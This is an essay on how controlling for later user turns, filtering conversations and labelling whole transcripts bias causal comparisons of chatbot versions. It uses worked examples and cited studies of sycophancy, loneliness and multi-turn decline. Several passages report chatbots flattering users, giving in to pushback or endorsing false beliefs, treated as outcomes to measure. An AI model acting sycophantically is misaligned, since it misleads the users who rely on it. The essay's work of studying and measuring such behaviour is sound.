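Montgomery and colleagues found the error in 35 (46.7%) of the political science articles they reviewed. Of these, 16 controlled for a post-treatment variable in a statistical model, 11 dropped cases because of one, and 8 did both. Nine articles conditioned on a variable that, according to their own results, the treatment had changed. The studies were randomised experiments, where it is usually obvious when the treatment happened. Montgomery and colleagues expect the problem to be worse in observational research and think peer reviewers encourage it by asking authors to rule out rival explanations.

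An experiment in April 2017 was designed to show how badly a control can distort results. Its 1,234 participants came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Everyone read a short biography of Allison Eid, a justice on the Colorado Supreme Court. For a randomly chosen group, the biography added that Donald Trump had named Eid as a possible nominee to the US Supreme Court. Participants then rated how likely they would be to vote to keep Eid in office, on a four-point scale. Most leaned Democratic, and the endorsement lowered support for Eid.

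A reviewer might suggest that people were reacting to Eid's apparent ideology and not to Trump. Participants had placed themselves on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative before reading the biography, and placed Eid on it afterwards. An analyst could therefore control for the distance between the two, or split the sample by it:

| Analysis | Estimated effect of the endorsement |
|---|---|
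| Everyone, with no control | −0.214 |
| Everyone, controlling for distance from Eid | −0.057 (not significant) |
| Only people within one point of Eid | +0.257 |
| Only people further from Eid | −0.460 |

The first row gives the valid estimate. The estimates in the last two rows are highly significant and have opposite signs, so a researcher could use the same experiment to claim that the endorsement helped Eid among like-minded people.

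That claim would be wrong because the endorsement changed who counted as like-minded. It moved participants' average placement of Eid from 3.8 to 4.8, towards the conservative end of the scale. Among people who felt close to Eid, those who had read about the Trump endorsement placed themselves at 4.6 on average, compared with 3.7 for those who hadn't. The analysis therefore compares fairly conservative people who knew about the endorsement with centrists who didn't. Participants' own ideology, a pre-treatment variable, was equal on average across the two full groups, but splitting the sample by distance from Eid unbalanced it.

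Montgomery and colleagues also reanalysed a laboratory game that Dickson, Gordon and Huber had published in 2015. Citizens decided whether to pay into a common pot, an authority could penalise one of them, and the citizens could then help or hinder the authority. The experiment varied whether the authority earned a salary or was paid from the penalties, and whether citizens could see who had contributed. The original analysis left out groups in which the authority had targeted a contributor, and some of its models controlled for behaviour in earlier rounds, even though the treatments could affect both the targeting and the earlier behaviour.

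With the exclusions and controls, hiding information from citizens under a salaried authority had an effect of −0.719, significant at the 5% level. Without them, the effect was −0.575 and not distinguishable from zero. When citizens had limited information, the effect of paying authorities from penalties was −0.915 with the exclusions and controls and −0.368 without them, though neither figure was significant. When citizens had full information, the same payment scheme had a clear effect in both analyses, −0.790 with the exclusions and controls and −1.055 without them. The standard errors are large, between about 0.3 and 0.6, so this reanalysis is weaker evidence than the judge experiment, but it does show that the error can affect some of a study's findings and not others.

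### Why the data cannot reveal the error

In the judge experiment, the researchers could see the imbalance because they had asked about ideology beforehand. An analyst with a chat log usually has no such measure, so several different descriptions of the users fit the data equally well.

Take the counts of messages and believers in the mast example. Suppose that half the users have some unrecorded trait that makes them 40 points more likely to restate the claim firmly. Each of the following accounts reproduces all of the counts that the analyst can see:

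| The unrecorded trait | Its effect on final belief | Effect of a firm message on belief | Direct effect of sycophancy | Error in the controlled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong conviction at the start | +50 | +20 | +10.0 | −9.5 |
| A blunt writing style | 0 | +43.8 | +0.5 | 0 |
| A liking for argument | −20 | +53.3 | −3.3 | +3.8 |

All figures are in percentage points, and the controlled estimate is +0.5 in every row. This estimate misses nearly all of the direct effect if the trait is strong conviction, is exactly right if it is a blunt style, and has the wrong sign if it is a liking for argument. A million more conversations would have the same proportions, so they would not help the analyst choose among the three accounts. The total effect is 18 points in all three, and the analyst can get it by ignoring the later messages.

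Researchers often defend a control variable by testing whether it differs between the randomised groups, and keep it if they find no significant difference. Montgomery and colleagues reject this approach for two reasons. A small study can easily miss a real difference, and the treatment may affect people in opposite ways, so that the groups' averages match even though different people have the high and low values.

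Suppose that 500 of 1,000 users write firmly to each version. With the ordinary chatbot, 400 of those 500 were strongly convinced at the start. With the sycophantic one, only 250 were, because it encourages doubtful users to write firmly, while some convinced users see no need to repeat themselves once it agrees with them. The test finds no difference. Yet if neither the chatbot nor the messages affect belief, comparing only the users who wrote firmly gives an error of 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.8), or −15 points. Comparing the remaining users gives an error of +15 points. Averaging the two results happens to give the right answer here, but an analyst who reported them separately would wrongly conclude that sycophancy has opposite effects on firm and tentative writers.

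### Good, neutral and bad controls

Montgomery and colleagues advise never conditioning on a post-treatment variable. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2019) instead uses 17 small causal diagrams to show when controlling for a variable, Z, reduces bias in the estimated total effect, increases it or does neither. The answer depends on Z's place in the diagram, so knowing whether Z comes before or after treatment is not enough to determine it.

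Their diagrams are abstract, but most have a counterpart in chatbot logs:

| Possible control | Place in the diagram | Should the analyst use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Opening message, when T is the stance of the first reply | Causes both T and Y | Yes |
| Subscription plan, when users choose their model | Lies between users' unrecorded traits and T | Yes, if the traits affect the choice only through the plan |
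| Conviction, measured before random assignment | Causes Y but not T | Optional; it can make the estimate more precise |
| Phone or keyboard | Causes M but not T | Optional; it can make the estimate more precise |
| Data centre that handled the request, if it depends on the model | Result of T, with no link to Y | Harmless, but it can make the estimate less precise |
| Firmness of the later message | Mediator, and also a collider if U is unrecorded | No |
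| Tone score computed from the later message | Result of a mediator | No |
| Whether the user afterwards complains to the council | Result of Y | No |

The tone score is a bad control, even though it affects nobody, because it carries information about the message. Holding the score fixed partly holds the message fixed. Controlling for a rough score instead of the full text therefore reduces the error but doesn't remove it.

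Controlling for complaints to the council causes a different problem. If the chatbot affects belief and belief leads to complaints, comparing only people who complained distorts the size of the effect. But if the chatbot has no effect on belief, controlling for complaints doesn't create a false one. Cinelli and colleagues note that such an analysis can therefore still test whether the effect is zero, though it can't measure the effect's size. This is not true of message firmness, where the control produced an estimate of −9.5 points when the true effect was zero.

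Controlling for the data centre can be harmless even though it is a post-treatment variable, and Cinelli and colleagues describe a case where a post-treatment control helps. Suppose data centres delete logs under different rules, and privacy-minded users can also have theirs deleted. The surviving logs are a selected sample, in which the model version may be correlated with users' attitudes to privacy. Controlling for the data centre removes this source of correlation.

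This is an exception to the advice of Montgomery and colleagues, but it rarely applies to later user turns. A data centre is a safe control because nothing about the user affects both it and the outcome, whereas a user's message almost always reflects traits that also affect what she ends up believing.

### Can a pre-treatment variable be a bad control?

Cinelli and colleagues also argue that some pre-treatment variables are bad controls, which they say contradicts the traditional view in econometrics textbooks. The disagreement matters when users choose their own model or when T is the stance of a reply. If a company assigns models at random, nothing about the user affects T, so this problem can't arise.

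Imagine a chatbot app with a health-tracking feature and 1,000 users. Of these users, 250 are only gadget enthusiasts, 250 are only health worriers, 250 are both and 250 are neither. Enthusiasts choose the new model and everyone else keeps the old one. Worriers have a 60% chance of blaming the phone mast, and others have a 10% chance. The model has no effect, and a plain comparison correctly shows this, with 35% of users blaming the mast under either model.

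Now the analyst controls for health tracking, a feature people started using before they chose a model. Among the 750 people who track their health, half of those on the new model are worriers. All of those on the old model are worriers, because worry is their only reason to use the feature. The rate of belief is 35% on the new model and 60% on the old one, so the new model appears to lower belief by 25 points. This happens because health tracking is a collider, even though it comes before the treatment.

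The example works only if health tracking has no effect of its own on either belief or the choice of model. In practice, someone who looks at sleep data every morning may become both more worried about the mast and more interested in a model that can analyse the data. Health tracking is then a confounder as well as a collider. Either leaving it out or including it causes bias, and the analyst has to judge which bias is smaller. This is the best argument for the traditional advice. Opening messages and past conversations often do affect which reply a user gets and what she believes, so leaving them out because they might also be colliders would usually be a mistake.

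Cinelli and colleagues describe another bad pre-treatment control that is easier to recognise. Suppose an app shows a random half of its users a banner recommending the new model, but anyone can choose it. The banner affects the choice and has no other connection to the outcome. Controlling for the banner removes the random part of people's choices and leaves the part that comes from their own traits, so any bias those traits cause gets larger. This is known as bias amplification.

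In a simple linear example, controlling for the banner doubles the error. Let T be how much someone uses the new model, and suppose T = Z + U, where Z is the banner's influence and U is the user's enthusiasm. Z and U are independent, each with variance 1. Let the outcome be Y = U, so the model has no effect. A regression of Y on T gives a coefficient of cov(Y, T)/var(T) = 1/2, although the true effect is 0. Adding Z as a control raises the coefficient to 1, because once Z is fixed, all the remaining variation in T comes from U. A company knows which banners it showed at random, so it should be able to avoid this mistake.

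### Time spent with ChatGPT

Researchers studying how chatbots affect wellbeing often want to hold the amount of use fixed, but a chatbot can influence how long people talk to it. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomised trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which this problem arose.

A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), also describes the trial. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished, and asked them to use a ChatGPT account for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a voice with an engaging personality or a more distant, professional voice. They also assigned each person one of three tasks: personal conversations, non-personal conversations or conversations about whatever the participant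 liked. At the end they measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

The main regressions predicted these outcomes from the assigned voice or task, controlling for age, gender and time spent with the chatbot. With time held fixed, people in both voice conditions were less lonely and less dependent than people who had only text, and reported less problematic use. People assigned personal conversations were lonelier than people assigned open-ended ones, but were less dependent and reported less problematic use. People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier and socialised less.

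Unlike age and gender, time spent using ChatGPT is not a safe control. The conditions had similar numbers of participants, but among the 10% who used ChatGPT the most (about 98 people), the most common condition was the engaging voice with no set task. Chance may explain some of this because the group is small, but an engaging voice probably affects how long people talk.

Loneliness can also lead people to talk for longer. If an engaging voice keeps ordinary users talking for twenty minutes a day, while only very lonely people type for that long, then a comparison at twenty minutes is between ordinary voice users and very lonely text users. The voice would look better for people than it is. The published result is in that direction, though this doesn't prove that bias produced it.

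Two things probably limit the error. The regressions also controlled for how lonely each person was at the start, so only later or unmeasured differences, such as a break-up in the second week, can cause it. Most participants also did little more than the required minimum, so their amounts of use were similar. Fang and colleagues report an average of about 5.3 minutes a day.

The researchers measured loneliness and socialising before the trial, but they first measured dependence and problematic use at the end of week one, after participants had already used their assigned version for a week. They reported that people who began with high dependence and problematic use improved more with the engaging voice than with text. Because those starting values came after a week of treatment, the voice may already have influenced who counted as highly dependent. It's understandable that nobody asked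 about dependence on a chatbot before people had used it, but nearly all such trials could now do so, since most participants will have used one before.

Claims about time spent need separate treatment because the researchers did not assign how long people used ChatGPT beyond the minimum. Fang and colleagues write that long daily use can reinforce bad outcomes such as socialising less. The team is more careful in a summary from the MIT Media Lab, which lists duration of use among the factors for which the study cannot establish causation. In MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*, Fang also warns against concluding that more use is necessarily bad. This caution is right because lonely people may simply use the chatbot more.

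These warnings are about treating time as a cause, and they don't mention that controlling for time can bias the comparison between voice and text, even though the researchers assigned voice and text at random. The companion paper also plots the average change in each outcome by assigned voice and task, without controlling for time. That plot is a better guide than the regressions to the effect of giving people one version instead of another, although it covers only people who completed the trial.

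A larger experiment avoided the problem by assigning who used chatbots. Fortune (2026) describes a study of 12,365 people, half of whom had personal conversations with AI chatbots for 28 days while the rest lived as usual. Compared with the control group, the chatbot group reported more loneliness, lower life satisfaction and slightly more depressive feelings, and spent less time with family and friends in person, even though they found the conversations pleasant.

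In the MIT and OpenAI trial, participants were less lonely on average by the end. But all of them were using ChatGPT, so the change could have come from the chatbot, the season or the experience of being in a study. The larger experiment had a control group, so its researchers could separate these causes and estimate the effect of a month of conversations without comparing heavy users with light ones.

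## How filtering conversations biases comparisons

Keeping only some of the conversations is also conditioning. The error is easier to miss than with a regression control because filtering tends to happen early, during data cleaning, and the later analysis may look like a plain comparison of randomised groups. In some of the political science experiments that Montgomery and colleagues reviewed, researchers removed people who failed an attention check, did not comply with the treatment, or failed a test of whether the treatment had registered.

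Suppose a company randomly assigns 1,000 users to model A and 1,000 to model B. Half of each group are committed to the belief that a phone mast is making them ill. Only model B contradicts this belief. With model A, 80% of both committed and uncommitted users stay to turn five. With model B, 80% of uncommitted users stay but only 40% of committed users do, because more of them get annoyed and leave. The bad outcome is later buying a useless radiation shield. With either model, 50% of committed users and 10% of uncommitted users buy one, whether or not they stay to turn five.

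| | Committed users who stay | Uncommitted users who stay | Stayers who buy a shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 400 of 500 | 400 of 500 | 240 of 800 (30%) |
| Model B | 200 of 500 | 400 of 500 | 140 of 600 (23.3%) |

In each group, 300 of the 1,000 users buy a shield, and every user would have made the same choice with the other model. But an analyst who keeps only the conversations that reached turn five would report that model B reduces purchases by 6.7 points. Model B looks safer because it caused 200 more of the users most likely to buy a shield to leave before then.

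### What the usual filters select

Requiring a minimum number of turns can remove most of the data, even though it seems harmless in a study of long conversations. One such study, *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026), uses only English technical conversations of 5–10 rounds from WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations. In the customer-service logs described in *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), 24.3% of conversations had a single user turn and the median was three, so a five-turn minimum would drop at least half of the conversations.

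The model's replies affect which users reach the minimum conversation length. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports an experiment on how talking to an AI reduces belief in conspiracy theories. Excluding people whose first AI message failed to load, 3.72% of those assigned a full dialogue dropped out before the final rating, compared with 0.83% of those who got a single message and 0.98% of the control group. The full dialogue presumably took longer, so some of the people who dropped out may have been bored rather than annoyed at being contradicted. People using a chatbot at home have less reason to finish than people in a study, so the difference could be much larger there.

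Some replies may keep people talking. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. After either the person or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. The regression for this result controlled for how far through the conversation each message came. That position depends on the conversation's final length, so the regression largely compares long conversations with short ones. It can't show whether romance prolongs conversations or long conversations turn romantic, and Moore and colleagues allow for both.

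Filtering by user rating causes a similar problem. If an analyst keeps only conversations with a thumbs-up, those in which the model contradicted the user will mostly come from people who take correction well.

Pushback is a riskier filter because users mostly push back against replies they dislike. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations and found sycophancy in 18% of those with pushback and 9% of those without. Anthropic's explanation is that pressure makes it harder for Claude to stay neutral. That is plausible, but the two groups differ in other ways. A user whom Claude flattered from the start had little to push back against, so her conversation probably counts towards the 9%. On the other hand, one of the grader's criteria was whether Claude maintained its position when challenged, which Claude can fail only if someone challenges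 it. Relationship conversations also had more pushback and more sycophancy than average.

Keeping only conversations in which users push back can reverse a comparison between models. In a hypothetical example, 100 users bring a false claim to a flattering model and another 100 bring the same claim to a blunt one. The flattering model agrees at once with 60 users and contradicts 40. Of those 40, 30 push back, and the model gives in to 6. The blunt model agrees at once with 10 users and contradicts 90. Of those 90, 60 push back, and the model gives in to 18. In conversations with pushback, the flattering model gives in 20% of the time and the blunt one 30%. But across all conversations, the flattering model ends up agreeing with 66 users and the blunt one with 28.

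A pushback filter also favours longer conversations. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports that later user turns often contain negative feedback, while positive feedback is rare.

Some researchers deliberately select conversations that went wrong. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of harmful chatbot behaviour, includes 229 WildChat conversations in which the first violation came after the opening turn. Anthropic tested new models on conversations, shared by users through the feedback button, in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic. These are good ways to find hard cases, but they cannot show how often a model fails in these ways in ordinary use, because every conversation in the sample already contains such a failure.

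### Users who would stay with either model

Principal strata are groups defined by what each person would do under every treatment, including the ones she did not get. Frangakis and Rubin introduced the idea in 2002. For the two chatbot models there are four such groups. If everyone who stays with model B would also stay with model A, each 1,000 users divide as follows:

| | Would stay with B | Would leave B |
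|---|---|---|
| Would stay with A | 600 | 200 |
| Would leave A | 0 | 200 |

Nobody can tell from the log which group a particular model A stayer belongs to, because she used only one model. But whether a user would stay with each model doesn't depend on which one she is assigned, so random assignment balances the groups across the two models. The users who actually stay still differ between models. All 600 of model B's stayers would have stayed with either model, while model A's 800 stayers include 600 such users and 200 who would have left model B.

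An analyst can still put limits on the effect for users who would stay with either model. Among model A's 800 stayers, 240 bought a shield. If the 200 people who would have left B were all buyers, only 40 of the other 600 bought one. If none of them were buyers, all 240 buyers are among the 600. With model B, 140 of 600 bought one. The A-minus-B effect is therefore between

(40 − 140)/600 = −16.7 points

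and

(240 − 140)/600 = +16.7 points.

This method, called trimming, removes the surplus stayers from one group, first assuming that they had the worst outcomes and then that they had the best. The two resulting estimates are often called Lee bounds, after a 2009 paper by the economist David Lee. Here the range between them includes the true effect of zero, but it also includes large positive and negative effects.

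These bounds depend on the assumption that nobody would stay with B but leave A. That assumption could be wrong, since some people enjoy an argument and would find constant agreement dull. Without it, as few as 400 of each 1,000 users might be willing to stay with both models, and the bounds widen to −35 and +60 points.

When the assumption holds, the bounds for a yes-or-no outcome are at most (p_A − p_B)/p_B apart, where p_A and p_B are the shares of users who stay with models A and B, and p_A is the larger. In the example, this is 0.2/0.6, or 33.3 percentage points. Trimming is therefore much more useful in experiments, where few people leave, than in logs where half leave.

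*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) reports an experiment in which 85% of people briefed on misinformation strategies finished the study, compared with 92% of the others. The people who finished may have been more patient or motivated. With those completion rates, Lee bounds for a yes-or-no outcome would be at most about 8 percentage points apart. For the study's two main comparisons, the bounds ruled out the possibility that drop-out alone had reversed the direction of either effect.

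Hackenburg and colleagues faced the same problem in two of the four studies in which they compared AI with human persuaders. Overall drop-out after treatment was only 5.0% and 4.3% in those two, but it was lower in the AI and control groups than in the human-persuader groups. The Lee bounds on AI's advantage were still above zero.

People can also drop out between the conversation and a later survey. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) had a model argue with people who held conspiratorial views about the assassination of Charlie Kirk. Belief in each person's own theory fell by 7.5 points on a 100-point scale compared with a control group. About a month later, 872 of the 1,042 participants returned for another survey, and there was some evidence that returning was related to the assigned condition and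 to belief after the conversation.

In an earlier experiment on the attempted assassination of Donald Trump, Costello and colleagues checked their follow-up results by giving more weight to people who returned despite being unlikely to. Someone with a 50% chance of returning would count twice, once for herself and once for a similar person who stayed away. The results held up. Weighting gives a single estimate instead of a range, but it works only if the researchers have measured everything that affects both returning and belief.

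### When there is no outcome to compare

If a user leaves the chatbot at turn two, a researcher could in principle still find out whether she later bought a radiation shield. But the researcher can't find out whether the chatbot's fifth reply was sycophantic, because there was no fifth reply. Similarly, if a model refuses a request, there is no answer to check for accuracy. Statisticians call this truncation by death, after medical trials in which some patients die before researchers can measure their health.

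Coppock (2018), in *Avoiding Post-Treatment Bias in Audit Experiments*, discusses an example from an experiment by White, Nathan and Faller. They emailed election officials to ask what they needed to do to vote, using either Latino or non-Latino white names. Officials answered 70.5% of the emails with white names and 64.8% of those with Latino names. The researchers also wanted to know whether the replies to Latino names were less friendly. Comparing only the replies that officials sent would be misleading, because the name affected who replied. Coppock reanalysed the data in several ways:

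| Comparison | Effect of a Latino name on friendliness, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Only officials who replied | −3.5 (95% interval −7.5 to 0.5) |
| Matched pairs of officials who both replied | −5.6 (−10.4 to −0.7) |
| All officials, counting no reply as "not friendly" | −6.1 (−9.5 to −2.7) |
| Officials who would reply to either name | Between −65.8 and +64.5 |

The range in the last row is wide because it allows for officials who would answer a Latino name but not a white one. Assuming there are none would narrow the range to about 9 points. The matched-pair estimate relies on another assumption nobody can check, that both officials in each pair would still have replied if the names had been swapped.

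Coppock's remedy is to count an unsent reply as "not friendly", so that every official has an outcome and stays in the comparison. This gives a valid estimate of how much a Latino name reduces the chance of a friendly reply. But the estimate combines the name's effect on whether officials reply with any effect on how friendly their replies are. The name reduced replies of any kind by 5.7 points, so most of the 6.1-point drop in friendly replies could come from officials who didn't reply. The estimate doesn't show whether the replies that officials did send were less friendly.

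Suppose the bad outcome in the chatbot example were a fifth reply that endorses the user's false belief, with the same counts as before. If an early exit counts as "no endorsement at turn five", the rate is 24% for model A and 14% for model B. Model A produces more of these endorsements, but only because it keeps more of the committed users talking. It is no more likely than model B to agree with a given user who reaches turn five. Counting early exits this way would be wrong for shield purchases, because it would miss purchases by users who left.

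Redefining the outcome also means deciding how to score a refusal. If refusals count as "not sycophantic", a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. If they count as failures, a model is penalized for refusing dangerous requests. Dropping refusals also biases the comparison, because a more cautious model is then scored only on the easier questions.

### The dispute over police records

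In the email experiment, the researchers at least knew how many officials had not replied. *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) examines a case where the equivalent number is missing. Police records cover the people officers stopped, but not those they saw and let pass. If race affects whom officers stop, comparing how they treat people of different races after a stop means comparing different kinds of encounter.

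Suppose police officers stop white people only for assault but stop minorities for both assault and jaywalking. Stops for assault are more likely to end in violence, so the records may show that officers used force against a larger share of the white people they stopped. An analyst could conclude that the police are biased against white people, even though the officers' decisions about whom to stop were biased against minorities.

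Knox and colleagues reanalysed police stops in New York City from 2003 to 2013. An analysis that ignores bias in who gets stopped would estimate that officers handcuffed about 10,000 black and Hispanic people because of their race. Correcting for that bias raised the estimate to about 56,000. It also raised the estimated share of uses of force against black and Hispanic people that was discriminatory from 10% to 39%. The correction needs an outside estimate of how many stops were discriminatory, because the records contain no information about people whom officers did not stop.

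In *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020) replied that such records can still be useful if researchers define the treatment and its timing precisely. Their example is a prosecutor who reads an arrest report and decides whether to bring charges. The arrest happens after the police officer sees the person's race but before the prosecutor learns of it. If the treatment is race as the prosecutor perceives it, the arrest is a pre-treatment variable, and a study of arrested people can estimate the effect of perceived race on charging.

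This requires a condition that Gaebler and colleagues call subset ignorability. Among arrested people with the same recorded facts, the race the prosecutor perceives must be unrelated to whether they would be charged if they were white, and to whether they would be charged if they were black. The condition can fail if the prosecutor has witness statements that the analyst has not seen and those statements are more common in cases with white suspects.

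*Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) calls this condition a knife-edge assumption. If officers stop white people only for assault but stop people from minorities for both assault and jaywalking, the condition requires the two groups to be equally likely to face force despite the different reasons for the stops. If race is also related to unrecorded differences between encounters, the bias from those differences would have to exactly cancel the bias from the stops.

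The objection is strong for a police officer who decides both whether to stop someone and whether to use force, because the same unrecorded suspicion can affect both decisions. It is weaker for a prosecutor who knows only what is in a file that the analyst can also read. A language model is more like the prosecutor, so an analyst who has its complete input can reasonably study what changes the fifth reply among conversations that reached turn five. The objection is stronger for studies of users' final beliefs, which, like the officer's use of force, depend on things that nobody recorded.

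Filtering for conversations that reach turn five is safe if a company randomly switches models just before the fifth reply, because reaching that turn is then a pre-treatment variable. If users had different models from the start, reaching turn five is a post-treatment variable, and filtering on it can bias the comparison.

Knox and colleagues also show that researchers could estimate the total effect of race on police use of force if they had a count of all encounters, including those that did not lead to a stop. This works because police used no force against people they did not stop. A company normally has the equivalent count, the number of conversations that began with each model, but researchers who receive an already filtered dataset may not have it.

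### Does behaviour get worse as conversations go on?

Users also filter the data by ending conversations at different points, so a graph of a model's behaviour by turn number covers a different set of conversations at each turn.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 coding conversations, half have easy tasks and half have hard ones. At every turn, the model fails 10% of the time on easy tasks and 40% of the time on hard ones. People with easy tasks finish sooner, so only 100 easy conversations reach turn five, compared with 400 hard ones. The overall failure rate rises from 25% at turn one to 34% at turn five, although the model does not get worse in any conversation.

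The rise has two parts:

change in the graph = (R₅ at turn five − R₅ at turn one) + (R₅ at turn one − everyone at turn one)

Here R₅ is the failure rate among conversations that reach turn five. The first bracket is the change within those conversations, which is zero in the example. The second bracket is the change due to a different set of conversations remaining, and it accounts for all 9 points.

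Real coding logs show signs of this selection. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) analysed 378 conversations from the public collections WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. User satisfaction, as rated by a language model, declined as conversations got longer. But bug fixing made up 11.5% to 15.1% of tasks in conversations of two to four turns, compared with more than 25% at turns five and six. The researchers explain that long conversations typically follow first answers that missed what the user needed. The lower satisfaction may therefore partly reflect which conversations become long.

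In conversations of up to four turns, 41.2% of models' failures to follow instructions came at turn two and 5.9% at turn four. Every conversation in the sample had a second turn, but many had no fourth, so the drop doesn't mean that models get better by turn four.

The study divided each longer conversation into fifths. The first fifth contained 16.5% of the failures and the last 27.3%. This method keeps the same conversations in every part of the graph, but the parts may contain different numbers of turns. If a turn's position is its number divided by the total, a six-turn conversation has one turn in the first fifth and two in the last. Some of the rise could come from this uneven split.

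*Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) avoids that problem by reporting rates for 449 sessions between older adults and a voice agent. In sessions about physical wellness, the share of the agent's turns labelled as drift rose from 3% in the first tenth of the session to 38% at 60–70% of the way through. In sessions exploring the person's past, it never exceeded 6%. Drop-out is unlikely to explain such a large rise, because the graph plots progress as a share of each session, so short sessions still contribute to the later points. The cause could still be what people tend to talk about in the middle of a wellness session, rather than the length of the conversation.

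Another approach is to follow the same conversations at every turn. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) does this to see how users' requests develop, tracking conversations with at least five user turns through turns one to five. Using a fixed set removes the second bracket in the equation, but it can create a false trend if bad replies make people leave. Suppose every reply has a 20% chance of failing, half the users who get a failed reply leave immediately, and no one else leaves. In conversations that reach turn five, the failure rate is then 11% at each of the first four turns and 20% at the fifth. The rate rises because the set excludes users who left after a failure in the first four turns, but includes those who left after a failure at the fifth.

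Drop-out can also hide a real decline in reply quality. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) describes WildChat users who abandoned a conversation and started a new chat. If people do this when replies deteriorate, the conversations that continue are the ones that went well. The problem is worse in comparisons between models, because their conversations end at different rates. In *One Battle After Another* (2025), a test of how long models can keep following instructions, the best models lost half their dialogues by around turn 15 and the others by around turn 10. At turn 12, a weaker model's score would therefore come from a smaller and more favourable selection of dialogues.

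Printing the number of conversations left at each turn helps readers judge such graphs. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) does this for interviews conducted by an AI. People who typed their answers wrote about 53 words at turn five but only 10 to 15 from turn ten onwards. Most interviews lasted beyond turn ten, so drop-out can't explain most of that decline. Drop-out could explain more of the decline in spoken answers, which fell to about 26 words by turn 20.

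A change in what users bring to the chatbot could also produce a trend. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) tests for this in four weeks of conversations with a companion chatbot based on GPT-4.1. The share of replies with "corrective friction" (roughly, some resistance to the user) rose from 2.9% to 6.0%. The mix of vulnerable states that users expressed did not detectably change from week to week (p = 0.578). This makes it less likely that users caused the trend, although broad categories could miss a change in what people wrote.

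Tests in which nobody can leave a conversation early give better evidence of change within conversations. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Models performed 39% worse on average when they got a task's details over several turns than when they got them all at once.

*FIGS* (2026) tested sycophancy in conversations with five user turns each. Under the basic prompt, 6% of the failures came in the first reply and 31% in the fifth. Drop-out cannot explain that rise, but the simulated users applied more pressure as the conversation went on. The test therefore shows that models give in more often later in conversations of this kind, but it does not separate the effect of the extra pressure from the effect of length.

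## How labels drawn from the whole transcript carry the model's influence

Labels can bring later user turns into a comparison even when analysts don't control for those turns or filter on them. Analysts might compare chatbot versions among "vulnerable" users, or adjust for users' expertise or intent. Logs rarely record these traits, so researchers have a language model infer them, often from the whole transcript. Although the traits sound as if they were settled before the conversation, a vulnerability label made this way describes how vulnerable the user seemed by the end, after the chatbot had influenced what she wrote.

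In the phone mast conversation, a classifier given only the woman's opening message would probably rate her as mildly stressed. If the chatbot agrees with her, she may write back that the mast is making her ill and nobody believes her, and a classifier given both of her messages may rate her as distressed and isolated. If the chatbot instead asks how much coffee she drinks, she might write about coffee, and the same classifier would rate her as stable.

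The label depends on her later message, so it is a bad control for the same reason as the tone score discussed earlier, even though "vulnerability" sounds pre-treatment.

Suppose a company randomly assigns 1,000 users to a reserved chatbot and 1,000 to a warm one, and 200 users in each group are vulnerable. With either chatbot, 50% of vulnerable users and 10% of the others end up with a false belief. The warm chatbot differs only in that more people mention distress to it. With the reserved chatbot, 50% of vulnerable users and 5% of the others mention distress, compared with 80% and 20% with the warm one. A classifier labels everyone who mentions distress as vulnerable.

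| Label from the whole transcript | False beliefs, reserved chatbot | False beliefs, warm chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 54 of 140 (38.6%) | 96 of 320 (30.0%) |
| Not vulnerable | 126 of 860 (14.7%) | 84 of 680 (12.4%) |
| Everyone | 180 of 1,000 (18%) | 180 of 1,000 (18%) |

An analyst would wrongly conclude that the warm chatbot protects both kinds of user from false beliefs and has more than twice as many vulnerable users. The classifier correctly identified everyone who mentioned distress, so reading the transcripts more accurately would not correct these errors.

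Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable User Simulation*, give the example of support logs in which an annotator labels a user "easily frustrated". If the chatbot's unhelpful answers caused the frustration, the label turns the chatbot's behaviour into a trait of the user. They call a label action-dependent if, at some turn,

P(label | history, user's message, reply) ≠ P(label | history, user's message)

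The reply helps predict which label the annotator will later choose. Their paper is about training simulated users, but the definition applies to any label. When versions are randomised, a clear difference between groups in how often the label occurs is a warning sign, as in the example, where it occurs in 14% of one group and 32% of the other. Equal shares would not show that the label is safe, for the reasons Montgomery and colleagues gave about testing controls.

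### When one judge assigns both labels

Using one judge to rate both the trait and the outcome causes a separate problem. If something in the text sways both ratings, the labels will be associated even when the trait and the outcome are not. *Assessing risk of bias*, a framework for medical studies, classifies this as systematic measurement error, in which a third factor influences the measurement of both exposure and outcome.

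Suppose 200 of 1,000 conversations are written in a dramatic style that has nothing to do with whether the user is vulnerable or the model sycophantic. The judge applies each of the labels "vulnerable user" and "sycophantic model" to 40% of the dramatic conversations and 5% of the others. Within each style, the two labels are unrelated. Overall, the judge labels the model sycophantic in 34 of the 120 conversations with a "vulnerable" user (28%) and 86 of the other 880 (10%). Vulnerable users would appear to get sycophantic replies almost three times as often, only because the judge applies both labels more often to dramatic conversations.

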